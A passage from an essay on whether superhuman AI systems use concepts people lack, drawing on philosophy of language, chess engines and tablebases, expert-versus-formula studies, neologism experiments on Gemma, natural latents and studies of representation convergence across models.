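He next considers languages that we can translate only in part. If a friend sees one kind of sailing boat and calls it another, they may have misidentified the boat or use the word differently. To decide which, we have to assume that they are right about most other things. We can therefore identify differences in someone's concepts only if we already agree with them about most things, and no evidence can force us to attribute a difference to their concepts rather than their beliefs.

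Davidson was writing about speakers, and a network's activations aren't sentences that anyone holds true. Researchers can also steer a network, which no interpreter can do to a speaker. They could therefore have good evidence that a network draws a distinction before they can translate it. Davidson's point about shared background applies better to networks. If a language model has concepts of colours, cities and grammar, researchers can describe an unfamiliar concept by how it relates to these.

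Other philosophers reject the link between language and concepts. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) gives counterexamples to Davidson's inference that if every language can be translated, there are no alternative systems of concepts.

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be things we could never conceive of. As Edward (2009) explains the argument in *Nagel on Conceivability*, people with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand some truths that we can. If there were beings as far above us as we are above them, they could presumably understand truths that we can't. Edward thinks this argument shows why the conclusion is natural but doesn't counter philosophers' reasons for rejecting it.

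Edward gives another argument for Nagel's conclusion. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show how on the board, but the child can't follow. More teaching doesn't help, because the child can only understand simpler cases. Yet the child has every concept in the explanation, including king, move and checkmate. In the same way, human language might be able to state every truth even if people couldn't understand all of them.

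People may be unable to follow a system's reasons because it has concepts they lack, or because it combines familiar concepts in a chain too long for them. Their failure to understand is therefore not enough to show that the system has concepts humans can't grasp.

In a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem, Colin McGinn called the limit that Nagel had in mind "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can't grasp what an electron is, and McGinn argues that humans can't grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

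The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning they could in principle understand anything that can be explained. One of his reasons is that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation a machine can. If so, machines can surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can build tools to make up for both.

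The comparison with monkeys shows that some minds have limits, but monkeys have no language in which to explain anything, so there may be no similar gap between humans and a more intelligent machine. Deutsch's point about computation is also incomplete, because someone could work through 10,000 weights by hand and get the network's answer every time without knowing why it was right. Even if he is correct in principle, a concept that takes a thousand years to teach is no use to a person who has to check a system today.

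### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, used his term "human window" for the range of programs that people can follow, given their limited memory and ability to calculate. A program that stores little knowledge and examines millions of moves lies outside the window because nobody can keep up with the calculation. A program that looks up every move in a huge table lies outside it on the other side, because nobody could remember the table. Michie and Johnston (1984) devoted a chapter of *The Creative Computer* to the idea.

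Two strong chess players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, encountered the second kind when they faced a program that played from a table. They wanted to know its strategy, but the only explanation available for each move was that it was in the table. The program was hard to understand because it had too few concepts rather than strange ones. It had no goals, risks or tactical ideas that could explain its moves.

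Michie wanted engineers to build programs around concepts that people could share. In 1983, he and Danny Kopec wrote a report for the European Commission on the dangers of a mismatch between machine representations and human concepts, and on possible remedies. The idea of such a mismatch is therefore much older than today's language models.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description might exist for any concept, but they want people and machines to share new words instead. A good new word has to be general enough to come up often, specific enough to be informative, and close to what the learner already understands. They take this last condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best at the edge of what they can do with help. Their proposal is therefore aimed at teachable concepts, and a word for a concept that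 people couldn't grasp would still mean nothing to them.

The researchers tried the idea on Gemma models. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added an invented word, put it into requests and trained only its embedding, using pairs of better and worse answers. The rest of the model stayed the same, so the word could only come to stand for something the model could already respond to.

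The researchers used one new word to request answers of a given length. In the test, none of the model's answers met the limits of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words without the word, and many more did with it. They used another new word to request variety. When they told the model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had about a 20% chance of including the right number, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made the model's guesses much more varied.

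Both words taught the model a human concept. A third was meant to do the reverse and capture what the model itself rates as a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on the best and worst of them. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Asking for "extremely not good" answers could produce a refusal, which is consistent with the low scores Gemma tends to give refusals. People can learn something about the model from this result, but they don't need any new concepts to understand it.

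### Words that only machines treat as synonyms

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could explain new words it had learned. They had a strong model write answers with seven traits, such as brevity or flattery, and used the answers to train a new word for each trait in Gemma-3-4B. They then asked Gemma for synonyms of each word. They also asked it a dozen open questions about the word's meaning and had a stronger model condense the replies into one long description. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma wrote of "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", though it had never been shown a description of the trait.

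The researchers checked these explanations by putting them into requests in place of the new word. The table shows what percentage of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each version closed. A score above 100% means the answers showed the trait more strongly than the examples did.

| Trait | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
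| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word. This may overstate how good Gemma's explanations were, because its replies could also display the trait they described, for example by using "like" often. The words for long answers and for "like" show that the method doesn't always work.

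Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that look wrong to people but have the right effect on a model. In an early trial, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a new word it had been trained to associate with single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The larger Gemini-2.5-Flash had not been trained on the new word, but the same request reduced its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

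Everyone has the concept of a short answer, so only the link between that trait and the word "lack" is unfamiliar. But Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* also reports that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone as asking for a "lack" answer. The new word also covered a trait of the examples that the researchers' label left out. That trait is at most an unnamed concept, because "short and terse" describes it well enough.

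Other odd synonyms may partly be synonyms for an existing word, because each new word started with an existing word's embedding. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both started as "single", and their synonyms included "unique" and "solitary". This wouldn't explain why some of the synonyms worked, although asking for a precise answer is a natural way to get a shorter one.

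The hardest trait in the follow-up comes closest to a concept that people can't use. The researchers trained a new word to elicit answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemini's ordinary answer. Gemma managed this 67% of the time with the new word, but only 28% when given five examples instead. Anyone can define this trait in a sentence, but a person would struggle to recognise it by reading two answers, so people can have words for a concept without being able to use it. The experiment showed that a model could learn to use the word, but it didn't test whether people could.

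A model might also do the teaching. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a conversational chess program that would work out what a player already understands, introduce a new concept under an invented name, set puzzles and answer questions. This is only a proposal, and they warn that it would be hard to evaluate because every student would have a different conversation. The approach also depends on the model's cooperation, so they recommend examining the network directly when there is a serious risk of deception.

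## The view that superhuman systems combine familiar concepts

A machine can teach people a new concept only if it has one, and some superhuman systems may not. They may instead work by recombination, which means reaching new results by combining familiar concepts in ways nobody had tried or could carry out.

The case for this view starts from the limits of human experts, who can have every concept a task needs and still do it badly. They work slowly, can hold only a few things in mind at once, and may judge the same case differently on different days. Each also knows only a small part of what other people know. A machine with the same concepts and fewer of these limits should do better.

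Breadth of knowledge alone can lead to a discovery. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group contained reports that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers turn cold and numb, often have unusually thick blood. The other contained reports that fish oil makes blood less thick. Swanson combined the two findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment, using only concepts that already had names.

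One system that exceeds experts in this way is enough to refute the necessity claim, but it would take many to cast doubt on the tendency claim.

### Formulas that predict better than experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' judgment with formulas that combined the same facts to predict things such as how well a student would do. The formulas predicted better. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that 25 years later, still no study had found experts doing better than a formula given the same information.

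The usual formula is a weighted sum. Suppose a university scores applicants on a test and on their school grades, each out of 10, and adds the two scores. A judge also gives both scores equal weight, but is generous or harsh depending on mood.

| Applicant | Test | Grades | Formula | Effect of mood | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 14 | −2 | 12 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 13 | +1 | 14 |
| Cal | 5 | 5 | 10 | −2 | 8 |
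| Dee | 3 | 6 | 9 | +2 | 11 |

If Ana later does best, followed by Ben, Cal and Dee, the formula ranked all four correctly. The judge ranked Ben above Ana and Dee above Cal, which puts two of the six possible pairs in the wrong order. The judge and the formula used the same two concepts in the same proportions, and the formula did better only because mood doesn't affect its rankings.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers go together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. If the judge's errors are unrelated to anything else, the judge's correlation with later performance is the formula's correlation multiplied by √(*S* / (*S* + *E*)), where *S* is the variance of the sums and *E* is the variance of the errors. If the formula's correlation is 0.5 and the errors vary as much as the sums, the judge's correlation is 0.5 × √½, or about 0.35.

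Dawes reports a gap of about this size. Eighty graduate students predicted the grades of 90 first-year students from ten measures, including test scores and ratings by classmates. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades. Researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the measures to each graduate student's predictions. The predictions from these sums had an average correlation of 0.50 with the real grades. Giving all ten measures equal weight raised the correlation to 0.60.

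The exact weights matter little. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated and vary equally, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.80. In five datasets, sums with random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign.

These averages could hide a few outstanding judges. But in another of Dawes's examples, 29 clinical psychologists used personality questionnaires to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. Five did better than a sum with equal weights, and none did better than a sum with fitted weights.

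A study by Hillel Einhorn most clearly separates the concepts experts use from how they combine them. Expert doctors recorded what they saw in biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated how severe each case was. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the details they had recorded did predict survival. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at putting it together.

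Someone who excludes lookup tables from the necessity claim can't exclude these formulas on the same grounds. But the formulas' advantage is often small. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined the results of studies on health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

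Weighted sums also suit tasks where a higher value on each measure is a good sign whatever the other measures are. Chess is not such a task, because an extra queen is usually enough to win but doesn't help a player who is about to be checkmated. So although the formulas refute the necessity claim, they don't help much in explaining how a system could master a task like chess.

### Search and evaluation

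Chess engines deal with this problem by looking ahead. An engine's evaluation scores a position as it stands, for example by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 3 for a knight. Its search tries out moves, the replies to them and so on, and applies the evaluation at the end of each line. It then works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move.

Suppose a queen can capture a knight that a pawn defends. Capturing the knight improves the material count by 3 points. One move later the pawn takes the queen, and the count is 6 points worse than at the start. A search that goes one move further rejects the capture, although nothing in the evaluation refers to defended pieces.

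Search can replace more interesting concepts in the same way. An engine that only counts pieces has no concept of a fork, but it will still play forks, because its search shows that it comes out a piece ahead a few moves later. It recalculates this each time and stores nothing about forks in general.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by combining familiar concepts. Its engineers, with help from grandmasters, wrote an evaluation function covering about 8,000 properties of a position, based on familiar ideas such as king safety. The machine examined around 200 million positions a second. By one estimate, an expert player sees about 1.2 million positions in a year, which Deep Blue could examine in six thousandths of a second.

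A one-point win in a six-game match is weak evidence of superiority, but later engines were clearly superior. Until 2020 the leading engine, Stockfish, still used an evaluation that programmers had written, with weights tuned by computer, and by then no human could compete with it. Stockfish is a better counterexample to the necessity claim than a tablebase, because it plays the whole game and doesn't need to store the answers.

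Stockfish's programmers then added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and the program became stronger still, so the old evaluation had missed something. The network may use a concept that chess players lack, or it may weigh familiar ones better, and the gain in strength doesn't show which.

### What strong players learned from tablebases

A chess program that could search every line to the end of the game would only need to evaluate positions as wins, draws or losses. An endgame tablebase stores the results of such a search, so it needs no strategic concepts such as an active king or a weak square.

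One of the first endings that the computer scientist Ken Thompson solved this way was queen against rook. Players already knew that the queen should win, but ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* recounts that many grandmasters couldn't do it against the computer's perfect defence. One of them, Walter Browne, lost a bet on it. He then studied the ending and won a rematch, just before reaching the fifty moves without a capture or pawn move that would have allowed a draw. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, Artur Yusupov, one of the world's best players, fails a similar challenge for a dollar. The book describes the play of the larger tablebases as "completely incomprehensible".

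Some tables overturned what experts believed. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that two bishops generally beat a knight if the fifty-move rule doesn't apply, though winning can take more than sixty moves. Many experts had thought that the knight could hold out, given the right defensive position.

Other players tried to draw advice from the tables. Between 1992 and 1995, the grandmaster John Nunn published three books based on more than twenty of Thompson's tables, and he finished them confident that people would keep finding explanations of such endings that were easier to understand. He had some success, since players can learn which positions to aim for and which old assessments were wrong, but nobody has learned to play the hardest endings perfectly from such advice.

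The tables had no rules for Nunn to copy. He studied their perfect play and found regularities in the game that the tables didn't use. The same could happen with any superhuman system, so if people learn a new concept by studying its play, that doesn't prove that the system had the concept.

### When a combination becomes a concept

Search and lookup are two extremes, and a system can also store rules. In the early 1980s, researchers compared all three on one difficult chess classification. A search took 7.67 milliseconds and about 2,100 words of memory, while a lookup table took 1.12 milliseconds and 67,700 words. The third program was a machine-built decision tree, a branching series of questions about the position. It took 0.96 milliseconds and 2,500 words, so it was slightly faster than the table and needed little more memory than the search.

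A tree like this is a problem for the recombination view. If a concept is a distinction that a system stores and reuses, a combination of old concepts becomes a new concept once the system stores and reuses it. The concept of a fork, for example, combines "piece", "attack" and "two". Two researchers could therefore agree about everything that happens inside a system and still disagree about whether it has formed new concepts or only recombined old ones.

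One way to make the disagreement less about wording is to ask whether the system computes a combination of familiar concepts once and uses the result in many places. If it does, changing the result should affect all those places. If the system instead recomputes the combination each time, or stores a separate answer for every case, a change in one place should not affect the others.

An example from economics shows how the test works. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) compares two farmers who want to learn how well different fertilisers work. One treats each fertiliser as unrelated to the others. The other knows that they all supply nitrogen, which helps crops grow, and so treats each one's effect as a shared nitrogen effect plus an effect specific to that product.

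Suppose both farmers try the first fertiliser and harvest 10 sacks more than they expected. The first farmer learns nothing about the second fertiliser. The other farmer, who knows about nitrogen, thinks the two fertilisers' effects have a correlation of 0.8 and is equally uncertain about each. If nothing else makes the harvest vary, this farmer should raise their forecast for the second fertiliser by 0.8 × 10 = 8 sacks. Nitrogen passes the test because the result changed a prediction about a fertiliser the farmer hasn't tried. In a network, researchers could steer a possible concept and check whether everything that should depend on it changes too.

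Davies and Sankar also prove that, in their model, the value of knowing the concept disappears as data grows without limit. A farmer who can try every fertiliser as often as they like will learn each effect separately and won't need to know about nitrogen. Tablebases are an extreme case, since they hold every answer. The result gives some support to the recombination view, because machines usually learn from far more data than people do. But even millions of games cover only a tiny part of chess, so forming shared concepts can still help a chess network, which also follows from the argument from limited memory.

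The test leaves some cases unclear. A network might use a result in three places or in three thousand, and there's no natural point at which it becomes a concept. Any rough duplicates of the result in the network would also make the test's outcome less clear.

A concept that passes the test isn't necessarily outside human vocabulary either. Someone who had never heard of nitrogen could still call it "whatever these fertilisers have in common". Supporters of recombination can accept any number of new concepts that a short phrase could describe. But they have reason to deny that superhuman systems owe much of their strength to stored concepts that can't be described so briefly.

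### Patterns that experts cannot name

People also have concepts without names. In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and such knowledge became known as tacit knowledge. One of his examples is that most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't say how.

Chess players have a lot of tacit knowledge. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds each to a master, a good club player and a beginner, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. With pieces scattered at random, the master did no better than the others. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, not from a better general memory.

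Simon estimated that a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns of pieces, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 100,000. The estimate is rough because it comes from a simulation of how many patterns a program would need in order to remember positions as well as a master. Chess has far fewer terms than that, so most of these patterns must lack names, though people could probably describe many of them by listing which pieces stand where.

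Finding 10,000 unnamed patterns in a chess program wouldn't be enough to distinguish it from a grandmaster. Researchers would also have to show that strong players don't already respond to the same patterns. A concept that players use without a name is still outside human vocabulary, so it would support the tendency claim, but it wouldn't explain why the program is better than they are.

Dawes points out that a grandmaster considers no more moves than a weaker expert, but plays better by knowing which moves to look at. Deep Blue relied far more on the number of positions it could examine. Kasparov probably had more unnamed concepts than Deep Blue did when they played.

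The formulas fitted to judges' decisions show that researchers can sometimes write down a tacit rule that the expert can't state. The researchers claimed only that a weighted sum predicts what the judges will decide, not that judges add up weighted scores in their heads. Similarly, a description in familiar terms may predict what a network does without matching how it does it.

### New ideas from familiar concepts

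Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, argue that machines can go beyond anything people have thought of. They collected 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. Many of these cases involved reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that bring more reward. A strategy can bring a high reward whether or not anyone has used it before, so they conclude that this kind of training can produce "ideas no human had produced".

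One of the main examples given for this view is AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. Go players call this type of move a shoulder hit, and they learn early to play it only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. The move astonished experts, but "a shoulder hit on the fifth line" describes it completely.

The poker program Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, also used a kind of bet that players already knew. With 100 dollars in the pot, professionals usually bet between 25 and 100 dollars, while Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Top professionals had long ignored such large bets, called overbets, because bad players made them for no reason. After the match, overbets became much more popular in high-stakes games.

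In the board game Diplomacy, where players command the armies and fleets of European powers, the program Diplodocus once gave up all of England, its home country, and later returned to finish in a very strong position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, has since copied some of its tactics, such as pushing into easily defended areas when under attack.

These ideas were new to experts, but describing them required no new concepts, as the recombination view predicts. On this view, machines can still discover things that nobody knew. It may also explain the proofs that machines build from known ideas, which a later section discusses.

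M-FOS, a method for training systems that influence how their opponents learn, comes closer to a counterexample. Researchers tried it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The trained systems found a strategy called zero-determinant extortion, which links the two players' scores so that an opponent who tries to do better helps the extorter even more. Theorists had described this strategy only about a decade earlier, so if the researchers had run M-FOS before then, it would have found a strategy with no name. But the basic idea can be explained in one sentence, so at most the concept would have lacked a name.

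The collection isn't a fair sample of what machines discover, because people tell stories about strategies they can describe. The descriptions also leave out the hardest part, which is knowing when to use the strategy. A shoulder hit on the fifth line is usually a bad move, and an overbet works only in the right situation and with the right mix of strong hands and bluffs. AlphaGo and Libratus must have had some way to tell the good cases from the bad, but the anecdotes don't show whether the systems used unfamiliar concepts to do so.

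A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, project leader David Silver recalls that it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. The new sequences are combinations of ordinary moves, so they fit the recombination view. The rediscovered ones are harder to explain on that view, because AlphaGo Zero started with no human concepts to combine.

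## The view that the world itself fixes which concepts are useful

AlphaGo Zero may have rediscovered human corner sequences because the rules of Go make those sequences good for any player. The natural abstraction hypothesis applies this idea to the whole world. Under this hypothesis, many different learners, human or machine, should settle on roughly the same concepts because a few summaries contain most of the useful information about a situation.

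A person can judge whether a pan of water will burn them from its temperature, without knowing the position of every molecule. A robot or an alien that had to avoid burns would have the same reason to track temperature. Philosophers have a related idea, natural kinds, which *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes as concepts that exist in the world independently of human goals. The chemical elements are a standard example.

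### Natural latents

The best-known advocate of the hypothesis is the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *Natural Latents* (2025), he and David Lorell start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions yet work completely differently inside. They work out when one model's concepts must still translate into the other's.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and agree on the probability of everything they might see there. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that they infer but don't observe directly. Alice's latent variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

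- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, one part gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container roughly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one chunk is almost useless for predicting the motion of molecules in a distant one.

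The main theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation. Alice can then calculate hers from any such variable Bob might use if and only if hers is natural. If each part alone reveals Alice's latent variable, it must be information that the two parts share, and Bob's contains everything they share. The converse holds because Bob could use the raw data in *X*₁ as his latent variable, which satisfies mediation trivially. Alice can calculate hers from that only if *X*₁ alone reveals it, and the same goes for *X*₂. If both agents use natural latents, each can calculate the other's, so they have the same concept in different notation.

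### Two batches of coin flips

The conditions usually hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip, and zero bits means certainty. In their example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She starts by assuming every bias is equally likely.

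Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Each batch will usually contain between 670 and 730 heads, so either batch alone gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, and redundancy roughly holds. If Carol didn't know the bias and saw 700 heads in the first batch, she would expect about 700 in the second. If she already knew the bias, she would learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so mediation holds exactly. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent.

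Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder summary, the side that came up more often. Carol starts with one bit of uncertainty about which side comes up more often in the first batch. Seeing only the second batch would cut this to 0.058 bits on average. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives a coin's bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 3 percentage points, so the more frequent side is in real doubt for only about 6% of possible coins.

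The theorem then guarantees that any latent variable satisfying mediation determines the winning side to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Bob might describe the coin by its bias or by how far someone has bent it, and Alice could work out the likely winner from either. The winning side is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Someone who knew only that heads had won the first batch would forecast more heads in the second after learning that the score was 900 to 100.

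### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both parts. A system that predicts better than people must disagree with them somewhere, and the theorem doesn't cover the parts of the world where they disagree. Some parts of the world also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts obey a strict constraint and are otherwise independent.

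The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob has Alice's concept. If he memorises the first 1,000 flips, Alice can estimate the bias from his record, but Bob doesn't draw or reuse any distinction between biased and fair coins. Similarly, a network might contain all the information needed to calculate a human concept without having that concept, and finding the right calculation could be very hard.

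Wentworth and Lorell do give an informal reason to expect more. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains everything two parts share, so a system with limited capacity should tend to store it. It is also the largest summary that a system can work out from either part alone, so a system with missing or unreliable inputs should tend to track it. This argument resembles the earlier one from limited memory, but it also predicts which concepts a system will store. Wentworth and Lorell present it as an intuition and don't prove it.

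### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In 2022 he wrote that an AI does not think in the concepts people use, and called such a system "utterly alien". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth adds that his own views on AI would look much like Yudkowsky's if he rejected it too.

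As an example of an alien system, Wentworth describes one that models the whole world as quantum fields, which modern physics treats as the basis of all matter. Its model would include people, since they are made of matter, but it would never use "person" or "company" as concepts. A commenter on the post objects that such a system could easily switch to human concepts when needed, as physicists ignore relativity when they solve simple mechanics problems. Wentworth asks why it would, since it could pass an exam by simulating the examiner as a physical object and writing whatever led to a high mark. He says he is playing devil's advocate and doesn't expect a powerful AI to work this way.

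The example shows that a system could predict people without thinking as they do, but it only weakly supports the tendency claim. "Quantum field" is a human term, so the example involves an ontology mismatch but no unfamiliar concept. The system would also need practically unlimited computation. With less, it would have to summarise, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is about which summaries it would use.

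Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is more moderate than his 2022 statement. He says it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, and he expects some overlap with human concepts wherever the task is only to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about what to do, and the least in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no general concept of "easy to understand". Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't use this concept internally as people do, though it might need the concept to predict people.

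Their views on chemistry or protein folding are therefore closer than their general statements suggest. Yudkowsky's main examples of concepts that depend on the thinker are human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Both matter a great deal for safety, but a system could predict how molecules behave better than any chemist without having either concept.

Another commenter raises the earlier argument that much better prediction may need different concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that this depends on the subject. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. But physicists have replaced many of their concepts since ancient Greece, and a more capable system might replace them again. Specialised concepts also depend on a purpose, since nobody would need the concept of a pawn without chess. Most superhuman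 systems work on scientific or specialised tasks, where the view that the world fixes which concepts are useful gives less reason to expect familiar ones.

### Whether models come to resemble one another

If the world fixes which concepts are useful, different networks should grow more alike as they improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed that they do, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the MIT group's claim that networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality".

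Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations. If a picture of a beagle and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, the overlap for that item is 0.3. More capable language models had a higher average overlap with vision models. Measures that compare all the items, near and far, also rose with the language models' capability.

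Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size alone can raise such scores. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić recalls asking why two random, untrained models should have any similarity. When there are many activations and few items, some measures give higher scores by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a pair of models with 24 and 32 layers has 768 chances of a high score.

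To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times. They set a threshold that unrelated data would rarely exceed, counted only the part of the real score above it, and rescaled the result so that a perfect score would still be 1. If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

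They did this for 204 pairs of models. For one common global measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. As ability rose, the models' representations became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They named it after Aristotle because of his interest in the relations between things.

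Even the local agreement may be coarse. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many items to choose from, the vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while the language model matches it to captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer become more similar to vision models as they improve at reasoning.

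Other researchers think the agreement between models may be more than local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items into one network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible. More capable models agreed more often on which items to link, though again not on the distances. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the finding of local agreement.

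Shi and colleagues also found that the correction can hide a global trend. In one family of language models with only three sizes, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend stayed positive. In another family, a different way of rescaling the activations reversed the trend even for neighbour overlap. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

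Any agreement between vision and language models is only weak evidence that the world fixes which concepts are useful. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so both kinds of model learned from material shaped by human interests. Superhuman skill may also depend on the fine distinctions the models agree on least.

### Models of molecules

Scientific models provide a better test because many of them learn from physical data instead of human descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some received a molecule as a string of letters and symbols and others as the positions of its atoms, yet their activations were noticeably similar. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had activations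 more similar to those of the best model.

One exception was MACE-OFF, a model trained on small molecules, which predicted their energies well but was not much like the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and one of the other models did much better on a more varied test. Even so, MACE-OFF shows that a model can be accurate on a task without sharing the other models' organisation.

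The similarity had other limits. On familiar kinds of material, models trained on the same data were especially alike, even if their designs differed. On very unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models did badly and their activations contained much the same incomplete information. Models can therefore be similar because they have failed to learn the same things, as well as because they have learned the same things. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models don't yet capture truly universal structure.

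Some of the agreement between models may also come from the inputs people give them. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) compares two models that both receive each atom's atomic number. It points out that if their agreement merely reflects the periodic table, the models didn't arrive at it independently.

### When machines agree on a concept people lack

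Even perfect agreement between machines wouldn't show that their concepts are familiar to people. Suppose someone in 1800 had built a hundred machines to predict the results of electrical experiments, and all of them had learned to track electrons. Their agreement would have been excellent evidence that the electron is a natural concept, at a time when no person had that concept. Similarly, all 59 of today's scientific models could share a concept that no chemist has.

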